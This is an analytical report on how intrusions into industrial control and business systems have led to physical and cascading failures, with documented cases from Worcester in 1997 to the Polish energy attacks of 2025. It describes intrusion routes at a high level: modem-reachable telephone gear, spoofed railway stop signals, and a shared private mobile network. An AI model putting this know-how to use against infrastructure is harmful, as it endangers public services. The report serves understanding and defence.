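# Cascading physical failures from intrusions into connected infrastructure: cases, base rates and failure patterns

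## What counts as a cascading physical failure

Computers run much of the equipment that delivers water, electricity, fuel and transport. Engineers call these computers and their networks operational technology (OT), as distinct from the business IT that handles email and invoices. An intrusion is unauthorised access to, or use of, a computer or network by a person, a program or an AI agent (an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps with limited human direction). Many intrusions result only in lost data and money, but some stop a pump or black out a district. Occasionally the stoppage also brings down another service that relied on the first, which is called a cascading physical failure.

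A physical consequence means stopped or altered physical operation, damaged equipment, a release to the environment, or injury. Lost data alone is not enough. The definition includes cases where managers halt a factory line because they no longer trust their computers, even if the intruder never reached a machine.

### The parts of a control system

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, describes the control loop, the basic unit of industrial control. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the level in a tank, and sends the reading to a controller, often a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC). The controller compares the reading with a target and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker, switch or motor. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures the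 change, and the loop repeats. *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (Makrakis, Kolias and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tank in which chemicals mix. Once the sensors show the right density, pumps draw the liquid off and fresh chemicals flow in. PLCs repeat their cycle every few milliseconds, so nobody can approve each decision.

Operators watch the process on screens that show readings and alarms, and they can change the targets there. When the equipment is far apart, as on a pipeline or railway, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects readings from many controllers in one control centre. It polls the sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, over radio, telephone line, cable or satellite. In NIST's rail example, the system monitors trains, signals, traction power and ticket machines,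 and it can stop a train from entering a section that is flooded or occupied by another train.

Engineers often arrange plant and business systems in levels, following a scheme called the Purdue model. Makrakis and colleagues put pumps, valves and sensors at level 0, controllers at level 1, operator screens at level 2 and the computers that manage the whole site at level 3. Business systems occupy levels 4 and 5. A buffer zone of intermediary servers should separate levels 3 and 4, so that no office computer connects directly to the plant.

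For most of their history, OT networks were not connected to office networks. *Cyber security of OT networks* (Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why that changed: staff wanted to run plants remotely, analysts wanted plant data, and cheap networked sensors were added to the same networks as the controllers. Many sites also keep a remote connection open for diagnosis and repair. The controllers behind these connections commonly stay in service for 15 to 25 years, and several common industrial protocols have no built-in way to check who sent a command.

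Refineries, chemical plants and nuclear plants typically have a safety system that uses its own sensors and logic to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed limit. Designers traditionally kept this system separate from the ordinary control system, but some newer designs combine the two. NIST warns that this could let a sophisticated attacker reach both at once.

Other protections involve no software. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the controller has commanded. A mechanical gauge shows the true reading when the screen is blank or wrong, and a hand-operated valve or breaker lets a worker move the equipment directly. With trained staff, these devices give a plant a manual fallback, meaning it can keep a process running or stop it safely without the affected computers. But NIST points out that operators may have to travel to a remote site,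 and that people react more slowly than automatic controls.

### From access to dependent services

An intrusion becomes a cascade in four stages. Someone gains access, the access affects control or communication, that disturbance affects the physical process, and the disturbed process affects services that depend on it.

In an invented example, a pumping station lifts drinking water to a hilltop tank, and the water flows down from there to a town and its hospital. A sensor measures the water level, and a controller starts the pump when the tank is half empty. An intruder gets in through a maintenance firm's connection (access) and keeps the pump from starting, while the operators' screen still shows a normal level (effect on control). The tank drains over ten hours (effect on the process). The hospital cancels surgery because it needs mains water to sterilise its instruments (effect on a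 dependent service).

The chain could have broken at several points. A mechanical float that rings a bell at low water would have shown that the screen was wrong. A worker could have driven out and started the pump by hand, and if the drive took an hour, the town would have noticed nothing. The event would then count as a near miss, because the intruder reached a system able to cause a physical consequence but the service never stopped. If the tank had held only forty minutes of water, the same intrusion and response would have ended with dry taps, so the outcome depended on the size of the tank, which the intruder did not control.

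In the middle of the chain, operators can lose their view of the process, control of it, or both. An intruder can change commands or alarm limits, or feed operators false readings so that they take the wrong action. Vardhan and colleagues observe that the eventual effect is largely independent of how the intruder got in. The method of entry is therefore a poor guide to how far a failure will go. The same deceptive email can lead to direct manipulation of equipment or to ransomware (software that locks files for payment) that ends in a plant shutdown.

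According to a 2006 Idaho National Laboratory survey, excerpted in *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies* (Petit and Lewis, 2015), losing the supervisory system will not by itself shut down a power grid. Operators can no longer monitor or work the breakers remotely, but the current keeps flowing. NIST describes a severe sequence in which a break in the supervisory system's microwave links leaves operators without monitoring or control, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout that reaches refineries, pipelines and water treatment. The two accounts are compatible because NIST describes what could follow if every later step also goes wrong. An intruder's presence in a control room, or even a blank screen there, is therefore weak evidence that a blackout was close.

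### Cascades, common causes and wide outages

In a cascading failure, a disruption in one infrastructure makes a component fail in a second, and the failed component then disrupts the second infrastructure. This definition comes from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*, as reproduced in *Cascading Failure*, an entry in CIPedia, an online glossary of infrastructure protection. Two European research projects later adopted it. If a hospital's water supply pipe runs dry but a tank on the roof carries it through the day, there is no cascade, because the hospital's work is not disrupted.

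Power engineers define a cascade differently. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, defines it as an uncontrolled, successive loss of grid elements after an incident at any location. A cascade in that sense can stay within one grid, whereas the 2001 definition requires it to cross from one infrastructure to another. Anyone who counts cascades therefore has to specify where one system ends and the next begins, and two careful people who draw that boundary differently can reach different totals from the same blackout.

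*Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, a chapter in a Wiley handbook on homeland security, covers both kinds of spread and any starting cause, including sabotage, error, accident, weather or overload. We can therefore learn something about blackouts started by intruders from those started by storms. The comparison is limited because intruders, unlike storms, can choose which components to damage, and the same chapter notes that a modest attack on well-chosen components can spread into a widespread failure.

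In a common-cause failure, several systems fail because they share a flaw, a supplier or an operator, and none of them brings down the next. Suppose forty water utilities use the same remote-access product, and an intruder exploits one flaw in it to stop pumps at twelve of them overnight. No utility depends on another for water or data, so keeping the first one running would not save the other eleven, although the stoppages can look like a spreading failure from a distance. More water storage would protect each utility's customers, but only varied equipment or a repair of the shared flaw would protect the group. The case also complicates statistics, because twelve stoppages with one cause can look like twelve separate events.

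A wide outage at a single organisation is not in itself a cascade. A manufacturer that loses its business network may close factories in five countries on the same morning, and the damage can be enormous without any outside service failing. If a supplier's plant then stops because its only customer has cancelled deliveries, a cascade has begun, and the evidence for it is in the supplier's records. NIST's sample impact scale makes a similar distinction. Its lowest level covers incidents with little or no effect beyond the company, and its highest covers those that hit several sectors or cause major disruption to community services.

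### Four kinds of dependency

A failure spreads from one system to another through a dependency, a link that impairs one service when another fails. An interdependency is a dependency that runs both ways, as when a power station needs cooling water and the waterworks needs power. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly sorted these links into four kinds, and their scheme is still the most widely used in homeland security, according to Lewis and Petit's *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*.

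| Kind | What connects the two systems | At the invented pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Goods or resources, such as power, water or chemicals | The pump needs electricity from a substation |
| Cyber | Information or data | The control centre needs the telephone network to see the tank level |
| Geographic | Location | The water main and a power cable cross the same bridge |
| Logical | Decisions, rules, money or markets | A regulator orders the station to shut after an intrusion elsewhere |

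Geographic dependency differs from the other types because neither system uses anything the other provides. For example, a water main and a cable may cross the same bridge. If a flood destroys the bridge, it cuts both at once, which is a common-cause failure. If the main bursts first and washes the cable away, the main's failure has caused the cable's.

The logical kind began as a catch-all category for dependencies that did not fit the other three. In *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, Petit and Lewis (2016) attribute it to human decisions and criticize assessments for rarely including it. Their 2015 slides give an example that did not involve an intrusion. The Chalk River laboratories in Canada made a third of the world's medical radioisotopes. In 2009, the government mandated a shutdown after heavy water leaks, when only one of the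 world's four other isotope reactors was producing, and this led to a worldwide shortage. Intrusions lead to similar decisions when managers stop a healthy process because they cannot tell what the intruder has affected, and an analyst who traces only pipes and cables will miss these stoppages.

Distance along the chain also matters. Lewis and Petit call a dependency first-order when one system serves another directly, and second-order when the service passes through something in between. The town's residents have a first-order dependency on the pumping station that supplies their water and a second-order dependency on the substation that powers it.

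### Base rates and exposure

A base rate is how often a defined event happens per unit of exposure, before anything is known about the particular case. Exposure, the denominator, is the amount of opportunity for the event to occur. Its unit can be site-years (one site-year is one plant running for one year), intrusions or hours of agent operation. If ten plants stop in 50,000 site-years, the count is ten and the rate is one per 5,000 site-years.

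Physical failures can be counted per year or per intrusion, and the two rates measure different things. If 10,000 intrusions occurred worldwide in a hypothetical year and ten of them each stopped a physical process, the frequency would be ten a year and the risk per intrusion would be one in a thousand. If intrusions then doubled and plants stayed equally well protected, the yearly total would rise to twenty, but the risk per intrusion would stay the same.

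NIST's guidance on risk assessment has separate ratings for how likely a threat event is to begin and how likely it is to do harm once it has begun, which it then combines in a grid. An event that is very likely to begin but very unlikely to do harm gets a combined rating of "Low", and so does one that is very unlikely to begin but very likely to do harm. The single label hides a difference that matters in practice, because a plant manager would prepare for the two events in quite different ways.

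The same guidance estimates the likelihood of accidents from historical evidence and data, but typically bases the likelihood of an attack on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. These can change faster than a historical average, which is a reason for caution with base rates of attack. Base rates are still worth using, because a judgement of intent with no record to support it is difficult to check.

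### What each kind of evidence can answer

Case reports, which describe single incidents in detail, can establish that a given chain of failures has happened at least once and where it stopped. They are weak evidence of frequency, because investigators tend to write up the striking cases. Incident registers, which list events under stated inclusion rules, provide counts, but only of events that somebody noticed and disclosed. Turning those counts into rates also requires a measure of exposure, which is often unavailable.

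Studies and models of how failures spread are evidence about the end of the chain, meaning which services fail after the first and how quickly. Laboratory tests are evidence about the beginning and middle. They can show that an AI agent or a human team is able to disturb a particular piece of equipment under set conditions. Their success rates apply only to those conditions and can't be used as real-world frequencies, because most plant operators never face that attacker and some have a worker on site who could intervene.

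Incidents involving AI agents in live systems come closest to direct evidence about agents, but they are recent, and calculating a rate would require knowing how many hours agents have worked with comparable access without causing trouble. The longer record of human intruders can fill part of this gap. It should apply best where the outcome depended on the plant, because a relief valve opens at the same pressure no matter who sent the command. Access, persistence and choice of target depend on the intruder, and an agent may behave quite differently in these respects from the people in the older cases.

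## Case reports: intrusions into telephones, alarms, radio and business systems

In most of the cases below, the intruder disabled a telephone system, a satellite service or an office network, which disrupted the physical operations that relied on it, and never sent a command to a machine. NIST classes such incidents as indirect, meaning that nobody is thought to have targeted the operational technology (OT) and that it stopped because something supporting it had stopped. The Dallas sirens and the Polish trains are borderline cases because a false signal made the equipment work as designed.

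### Worcester, 10 March 1997

On 10 March 1997 a teenager used a home computer and a modem to disable a piece of telephone equipment that served the airport at Worcester, Massachusetts. The control tower lost its lines for about six hours. The main record is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Juvenile Computer Hacker Cuts Off FAA Tower at Regional Airport* (1998), a press release that prosecutors issued when they unsealed the charges a year later. The case was the first federal prosecution of a juvenile for a computer crime. It ended in a plea agreement, so the details were never tested at trial.

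The equipment was a digital loop carrier, which merges the traffic of hundreds of copper telephone lines onto one fibre-optic cable to the telephone company's central office. Donald Stern, the US Attorney, compared it to the circuit breaker box in a house. If the box fails, every socket goes dead, even if the wiring is sound. The telephone company, NYNEX (later part of Bell Atlantic), had made its loop carriers reachable by modem so that technicians could change and repair service remotely. The teenager found the modems' telephone numbers. At about 9:00 a.m. he connected to the airport's loop carrier and altered data it needed to work, cutting off service until about 3:30 p.m.

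The telephones went dead in the Federal Aviation Administration's control tower, the airport fire department, the security office, the weather service and several private air freight companies. Controllers also lost the tower's main radio transmitter, although nobody had touched it, because it was linked to the tower through the same loop carrier as the telephones. A circuit that let approaching pilots switch on the runway lights by radio also ran through the loop carrier and stopped working. Controllers whose telephones fail would naturally turn to the radio, but at Worcester the main transmitter depended on the same box as the telephones, which a list of the airport's telephone users would not have revealed.

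Prosecutors wrote that the outage threatened public health and safety, but they reported no accident, injury or diverted flight. They did not explain how the controllers kept working, though the phrase "main radio transmitter" suggests that the tower had another one. It also helped that the whole outage fell in daylight, when pilots have less need of runway lights. Worcester counts as a cascade, but the record documents only one step of it and doesn't show whether any flight was late.

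At about 3:30 p.m. the teenager disabled a second loop carrier, which served the town of Rutland, and changed its identification to "Jester". Telephone service failed throughout the area. NIST puts the number of homes and businesses cut off at 600, while the prosecutors gave neither a number nor a duration. The airport and Rutland outages resulted from the same weakness, rather than one causing the other. According to Stern, that weakness also affected hundreds of identical computers around New England and thousands across the country. A much wider common-cause failure was therefore possible.

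The same teenager had copied customers' prescriptions from a pharmacy's computer four times. This seriously breached their privacy but had no physical consequences. He received two years' probation without a modem and 250 hours of community service, and had to pay restitution and forfeit his equipment. Stern said the agreement took account of his "lack of malevolence".

Later writers have described more damage than the official account does. Brand (1998), in *Hack Attack*, told readers of a local newspaper that the teenager "brought down" the control tower, which had lost its lines and main transmitter. *What needs to be done* (2008), a prize essay in a computing journal, has the airport outage "creating delays across the nation", but the Justice Department release it cites mentions no delays. NIST also lists a printer that controllers used to track flights among the equipment lost, and refers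 readers to a CNN report. The printer is plausible, but it is not in the official account.

Sources also disagree about the teenager's intent. On a security mailing list in 2002, Chris Wysopal wrote that the teenager had cut off the airport "unwittingly". Scott (2002), in *Lights' malfunction at airport attributed to computer glitch*, replied, drawing on interviews for a documentary, that the teenager had known what the system was supposed to do but apparently had not believed it. Either version is consistent with the charge that he disabled the loop carrier deliberately. Anyone counting incidents who relied on the essay would record a national transport disruption, whereas the evidence supports a six-hour outage at one regional airport.

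### Alarms, displays and signals

Operators at the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio lost some of their monitoring systems but kept control of the plant. On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between database servers, flooded the site's network with traffic until the computers could no longer communicate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official account is *NRC Information Notice 2003-14* (2003). By 4:50 p.m. the operators had lost a display of safety readings, which was unavailable for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which was unavailable for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

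The company's firewall blocked the type of traffic the worm used, but the worm came in from the infected server of a consultant who supplied software to the company, over a private line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. It then spread from the corporate network to the plant's. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. In February 2002, a Commission order had warned plant operators about connections that bypass protective measures. The company's IT staff dealt with the order and did not tell the plant engineers what they had done.

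Several things limited the harm. According to a SecurityFocus report carried by OODA Loop (2003), the plant's control and protection functions kept working, and the safety display had an analogue backup that the worm could not affect. The reactor had been out of service since February 2002, when workers found a hole in its head. The worm existed only in the server's memory, so staff removed it by switching the server off. They then installed the repair before reconnecting the server to the network.

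The Nuclear Regulatory Commission judged the event not significant. Its staff added in a press release, *NRC Issues Information Notice on Potential of Nuclear Power Plant Network* (2003), that neither lost system affects safe operation. A Commission spokesman made a narrower claim to CBS News, saying that the two systems do not formally count as safety equipment, although operators use them to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents.

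Markey (2003), a member of Congress, challenged this reasoning in a letter to the Commission's chairman. He pointed out that the safety display dated from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where monitoring equipment had failed, and that it sent readings to the Commission's operations centre in real time. He asked what the infection would have done at a fuelled and running reactor, and whether staff there could have switched off the server without first stopping the reactor. Those questions can't be answered from the 2003 event, because Davis-Besse had no fuel in its reactor at the time. Markey also complained that the Commission had taken seven months to notify other plants, and asked whether it would have notified them at all if he had not written.

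The Davis-Besse incident was not a cascading physical failure, because no physical process stopped or changed. Even "near miss" overstates it, because the two lost systems helped people monitor the plant and the protection functions did not depend on them. The worm's passage through three networks was the spread of an infection rather than a cascade. The plant's computers failed because the worm reached them, not because they lost anything the consultant's server provided.

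All 156 of Dallas's outdoor warning sirens began to sound at 11:42 p.m. on Friday 7 April 2017, and staff did not silence the whole system until 1:17 a.m. (City of Dallas, *Update on Dallas sirens*, 2017). Stengle (2017), in *Not so silent night*, reported from the city's news conference that the sirens ran through about fifteen 90-second cycles. The city believed that the intruder was in the Dallas area and asked the federal communications regulator to help find the source. It chose not to disclose how the intruder got in.

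Engineers silenced the sirens by manually shutting down the radio system and its repeaters, which relay the signal, according to The Express Tribune. This left a city of 1.6 million people without sirens while engineers worked to restore the system, which officials hoped to do by Sunday. If a storm came in the meantime, Dallas would have to rely on local media, emergency telephone calls and a federal radio alert system.

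The sirens also caused a surge in 911 calls. Stengle reported about 4,400 calls between 11:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., roughly twice as many as the city normally received between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. That is more than four times the average hourly rate for a normal night, but the increase over the usual rate for those hours was probably smaller, because calls tend to thin out towards morning. About 800 of the calls came in the fifteen minutes after midnight, nearly one a second. The longest wait was six minutes.

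The call centre was already under strain. The City of Dallas' *Overview of 911 Call Center Operations* (2017) reports that its average answering time rose from 3 seconds in the 2015–16 financial year to 57 seconds in March 2017, and lists call spikes, hiring and staff departures among the problems. From 15 March to 14 April, which includes the night of the sirens, the average was 9 seconds. That night's calls made up less than 3 per cent of the period's total, so an analyst with only the monthly figures would not notice them.

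The Dallas siren intrusion caused a small cascade that spread through people's decisions. The call centre did not depend on the sirens, but calls from frightened residents used up its capacity. The next morning the city asked residents not to call about sirens that might sound during repairs. In the 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies, by contrast, the intruders flooded the telephone lines on purpose.

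Signals stopped trains in two railway cases. In one, a computer virus called Sobig infected the Florida headquarters of CSX, a freight railway whose tracks also carry Amtrak passenger trains, in August 2003. According to NIST's summary, the virus shut down signalling and dispatching. Dark signals halted trains between Pittsburgh and Florence, South Carolina, and long-distance trains ran four to six hours late. Amtrak's delays count as a cascade if CSX and Amtrak are treated as separate systems, but not if the whole railway is treated as one.

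On the night of 25 August 2023, someone broadcast the Polish railway's emergency stop signal by radio and stopped about twenty trains near Szczecin. Further false alarms followed elsewhere that weekend. Trains brake automatically when they receive the signal, and the old analogue radio system could not check who had sent it. The state company that runs the tracks said that passengers had been in no danger and that traffic resumed within hours. Police arrested two men in the east of the country.

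The design of the Polish system and the transmitter's range both limited the harm. The system's safe state is a stationary train, so a false alarm causes delays rather than the deaths that could follow a false "all clear". Each train received the signal directly, which makes the stoppages a common-cause failure. The public record is thinner than the record for Worcester because it rests largely on statements from the first few days.

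### Services shared by many customers

Viasat, an American company, sells broadband through the KA-SAT satellite. On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, intruders disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems across Europe. Viasat reported that March that the intruders had entered through a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that managed the modems, and used ordinary management commands to overwrite data in the modems' memory. The company found no damage to the satellite. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States later attributed the attack to Russia.

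In Germany the wind turbine manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 turbines, with a combined capacity of some 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating because each has its own controller, which turns the blades into the wind and regulates output without outside instructions. The satellite link carried only remote monitoring and commands. Technicians spent weeks restoring the connections site by site, in many cases by replacing the modem.

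The modems failed from a common cause. The failure then spread from a communications service to an energy company, which lost monitoring of the turbines. It stopped there because electricity production did not depend on the link from minute to minute. This fits the Idaho laboratory's observation about power grids. However, the likely loss of output grew the longer the link was down, because a turbine that halted on a fault during those weeks would have needed a visit from a technician, even if staff could normally have restarted it remotely.

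Airport check-in desks were less able than the turbines to work without the systems that were attacked. On 19 September 2025 Collins Aerospace, a subsidiary of RTX, discovered ransomware on systems that supported MUSE, its software for sharing check-in desks and boarding gates among airlines. Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin were among the airports affected. RTX told US regulators that its customers had switched to backup or manual processes and that some flights had been delayed or cancelled. Brussels was the worst affected and asked airlines to cancel about half of the departures scheduled for Monday 22 September.

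Aircraft, runways and air traffic control kept working, and staff could still check in passengers by hand, but more slowly than usual. The number of flights that left therefore depended on how many workers an airport could find and how many of its airlines used the shared software.

The failure cascaded from a software service into air transport at each airport. Across the airports it was a common-cause failure, so a register could record it as one incident or several. RTX's filing is good evidence for the cause and the fallback, but it does not give the number of flights lost.

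### Business systems

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut down more than 5,500 miles of pipeline that carried over 100 million gallons of fuel a day to the east coast of the United States. Criminals had entered its business network through an old remote-access account and encrypted files there. NIST found no evidence that the ransomware directly affected the company's operational technology. Managers shut the pipeline to contain any damage. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told the Senate in June that they did so within about an hour of an employee finding the ransom note. The company began restarting the pipeline on 12 May.

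Filling stations across the south-east ran out of petrol, partly because deliveries were missed and partly because drivers expecting a shortage filled their tanks early. No official record separates the two effects. Fuel already stored beyond the pipeline delayed the shortage by some days. Colonial paid the ransom to obtain every available tool for recovery, and the government later recovered some of the money.

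Managers at one company shut down the pipeline because they could not rule out a deeper intrusion. The link between the infected computers and the stopped pipeline was therefore logical in the four-part scheme. The cascade began when businesses that relied on the fuel ran short. Nobody can now establish whether the pipeline would have been safe to run. The case is therefore strong evidence that ransomware in an office can lead to a fuel shortage, but it tells us little about how easily ransomware spreads to pipeline controls.

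On 27 June 2017 the Danish shipping company Maersk lost its office computers to NotPetya, malware that encrypted computers and left no way to decrypt them. The attackers had planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, which Maersk used in Ukraine. NIST notes that the malware was initially aimed at Ukrainian companies but spread worldwide, and that it also significantly affected FedEx, the drug company Merck and the building materials company Saint-Gobain.

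Ships at sea kept sailing, but port terminals could not work normally without records of where each container was and who was due to collect it. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at Davos in January 2018 that staff had rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. He said they had worked largely by hand in the meantime and kept the drop in volume to about 20 per cent. Maersk's annual report puts the cost at $250–300 million, which is a better figure to use than NIST's "over $300 million". The aluminium producer Norsk Hydro also turned to manual operation after a ransomware attack in 2019.

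NotPetya was a common-cause event across the companies it hit, and Maersk's own outage was a widespread failure within a single organisation. The outage began to cascade when it left lorry drivers and cargo owners waiting at Maersk's terminals, but Maersk's accounts cover only its own losses.

The effects outside the company are better documented for the intrusion at Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker. It discovered the intrusion at the end of August 2025 and shut down its systems to contain it. Its factories stopped on 1 September and began a phased restart on 8 October, more than five weeks later. The company has not published a full account of how the intruders got in. In its results for the quarter to September, it put the direct cost of the incident at £196 million, excluding the profit lost on cars it did not build.

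The factory closures were a wide outage with a single cause. They became a cascade when parts suppliers lost orders and sent workers home. In late September the British government offered to guarantee a loan of up to £1.5 billion to Jaguar Land Rover, saying it wanted to support the supply chain. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body that grades such events for insurers, estimated the total cost to Britain at £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations. That figure comes from a model, not the firms' accounts, so it is stronger evidence that the losses were widespread than of their exact size.

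The suppliers already had goods that nobody was collecting, so stored parts could not protect them. They needed cash to cover wages until orders resumed. Small firms with one large customer often have little cash, so the suppliers' survival depended on how long the carmaker stayed shut.

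## Case reports: intrusions into plant and utility controls

Other intruders have reached the computers that run the equipment. They have opened breakers, stopped turbines, spilled sewage and heated freezers full of food. An intruder with access to the controls can stop work directly, whereas at Colonial Pipeline and Jaguar Land Rover managers stopped it. In most of the documented cases, the failures intruders caused directly spread no further than those shutdowns did.

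### Sewage, centrifuges, steel and a safety system

In early 2000, Vitek Boden sent false radio commands to the system controlling the sewage pumps of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia. He had worked for the company that installed the system and had failed to get a job with the council. Pumps did not run when they should have, and alarms did not reach the control centre. Engineers looked for faults in the new system until one of them studied the radio traffic and concluded that a person was interfering. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel. The spills killed marine life but polluted only the area around the affected pumps. They ended after police stopped Boden's car on 23 April 2000 and found his radio and computer. A court later sentenced him to two years in prison.

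The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated from inspectors' counts of the centrifuges in place that Iran lost about 1,000 machines. The security firm Symantec found that the worm had infected roughly 100,000 computers worldwide, but no other plant is known to have suffered physical damage. The worm's creators limited the damage by making its destructive part run only where it found an arrangement of controllers that matched Natanz. Researchers and journalists generally attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it.

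Much less is known about an intrusion at a German steelworks. The evidence is one short passage in the 2014 annual report of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, a credible agency. Intruders moved from the office network into the production network, and parts of the control system failed. Staff could not shut down a blast furnace in the normal way, and the plant suffered what the agency called massive damage. The agency did not name the company or give the date, and it did not establish whether the intruders meant to harm the furnace. It mentioned no effects outside the works.

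In 2017 intruders installed malware called Triton on the separate safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. According to an American indictment unsealed in 2022, the malware caused faults that led to two automatic emergency shutdowns. The intruders went undetected after the first shutdown and were still in the plant's network when it restarted. The company lost production, but the safety controllers had shut the plant down when they faulted, as they were designed to do. If the malware had disabled the safety system without triggering a shutdown, a later disturbance could have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas. The United States has charged an employee of a Russian government research institute.

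### Power, heat and a dam

On 23 December 2015 intruders took over the operators' screens at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. The intruders also wiped computers and damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the operators could not simply close the breakers again.

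At the same time, a flood of automated calls to at least one company's call centre blocked calls from customers. A distribution company that has lost its control screens can normally use those calls to work out where the power is off. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The companies worked without full remote control for months after power was restored. The high-voltage transmission grid that supplied them kept running throughout.

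Almost a year later, on 17 December 2016, malware opened breakers at a transmission substation outside Kyiv. The outage cut about a fifth of the city's power consumption for roughly an hour, until staff restored the supply manually. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the industrial security firm Dragos, argued in 2019 from his reading of the code that the intruders had also tried to disable relays that protect equipment from electrical faults, so that restoring the power would damage the substation. He argued that mistakes in the malware prevented this. His argument is plausible, but no damage occurred that could confirm it. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers, whose group researchers call Sandworm, over a series of attacks that included both blackouts.

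In January 2024, intruders interfered with controllers at a municipal heating company in Lviv, in western Ukraine. The controllers then took inaccurate temperature readings and sent cold water to radiators. More than 600 apartment buildings went without heating for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos published the case that July with information from Ukraine's security service, and found no failures beyond the company's customers.

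In April 2025 an intruder gained complete control of a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, on Norway's west coast, and left it fully open for about four hours. This released nearly 500 extra litres of water a second, or around seven million litres in all, about nine times the volume of the Maroochy spills. Opening the valve could do very little harm, because the water was clean and the riverbed could carry far more. Nobody was hurt. That August the head of Norway's police security service blamed pro-Russian hackers, an accusation the Russian embassy rejected.

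### Poland, 29 December 2025

The attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 are unusually well documented. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, published its first account, the *Energy Sector Incident Report*, on 30 January 2026. It covers attacks on wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large combined heat and power plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* covers the attack on a smaller heat and power plant, which took investigators more than three months to understand. Poland had low temperatures and snowstorms when the attacks happened, so a loss of heating would have been dangerous.

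Wind and solar farms feed the distribution grid through substations, which usually have no staff. The local grid company monitors and controls each substation remotely through a small computer called a remote terminal unit. The intruders damaged these units at 30 or more farms, so the grid companies lost communication with the sites and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating because their output did not depend on the link, much as Enercon's turbines had kept running without their satellite connection in 2022.

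CERT Polska judged that the intruders had enough access to put generation at risk, but that Poland's power system would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. That judgement applies to the conditions that day and might not hold if more farms were affected or supply were tighter. In two cases the intruders also disabled protection relays, which would have made an ordinary electrical fault at the site harder to contain until someone replaced the relay.

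The large heat and power plant serves almost 500,000 customers. Suspicious activity there dated back to March 2025, and intruders had stolen passwords and examined machines connected with industrial control. On 29 December they tried to spread a program that destroys data, but security software on the plant's computers blocked it. Their earlier searches suggest that they had working access to the control systems, in which case the attack might have cut off the heat. But CERT Polska describes the aim as the irreversible destruction of data on the internal network, and the attack might only have crippled the offices. It would therefore be wrong to count the incident as a narrowly avoided heating failure.

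At the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 residents, the intruders did stop equipment. At about 7:00 a.m. several controllers stopped and locked the staff out. A steam turbine and the system that treats water for use in the plant shut down, which interrupted the joint production of heat and electricity. At about 7:30 operators began recovery work, resetting the controllers and loading backup copies of the control programs. The intruders were still in the network during this work and remained there until about 10:10.

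No customer lost heat or power. CERT Polska credits this to the operators' prompt response and calls the outage short, but does not give its length. It also does not explain what kept the radiators warm, though hot water already in the pipes, a separate boiler or a quick restart could each have been enough. The backups were clearly important, but resetting the controllers erased their logs, which made the later investigation harder.

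The plant's managers at first assumed that engineers from a contractor doing maintenance that day had stopped the turbine by mistake, and they reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska already knew about the other attacks that morning and opened an investigation because the stoppage might be related. Without those other attacks, the contractor might still be blamed. The engineers at Maroochy had made a similar assumption about their new equipment. Both assumptions were reasonable, because contractors and new equipment cause many more stoppages than intruders do.

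Investigators traced the attack to a small controller at the heating plant. They found that the controller had not been reachable from the internet and that the attack had come through a private mobile network. The local grid company used this network to communicate with equipment at sites that other companies owned, and each device on it had a SIM card. The plant's controller and a router at a wind farm were both on the network. Each needed to communicate only with the grid company, but the network allowed any device to contact any other.

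The intruders entered the wind farm, crossed the shared network to the plant's controller, and used that controller to reach the machines that ran the turbine. They spent a week exploring before they stopped anything. The grid company required farms to send it data over a restricted type of link that makes an attack on its own systems less likely, but it had set no requirements for the farm router's management connection, which the intruders used. The intruders later wrecked the plant's controller to hide their route. Investigators reconstructed the route from the mobile operator's records and surviving router logs, and they describe some steps only as the most likely explanation.

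The intrusion spread from a wind farm to a heating plant through a private mobile network, much as the Slammer worm had spread from a consultant's server to the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. This was not a cascade, because the heating plant used nothing that the wind farm produced, and a list of the plant's suppliers would not have included the farm. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack through a private mobile network, but it found in a survey that the same open arrangement was common in Poland, and it believes that many other countries have it too. Many sites could therefore fail from this one shared weakness.

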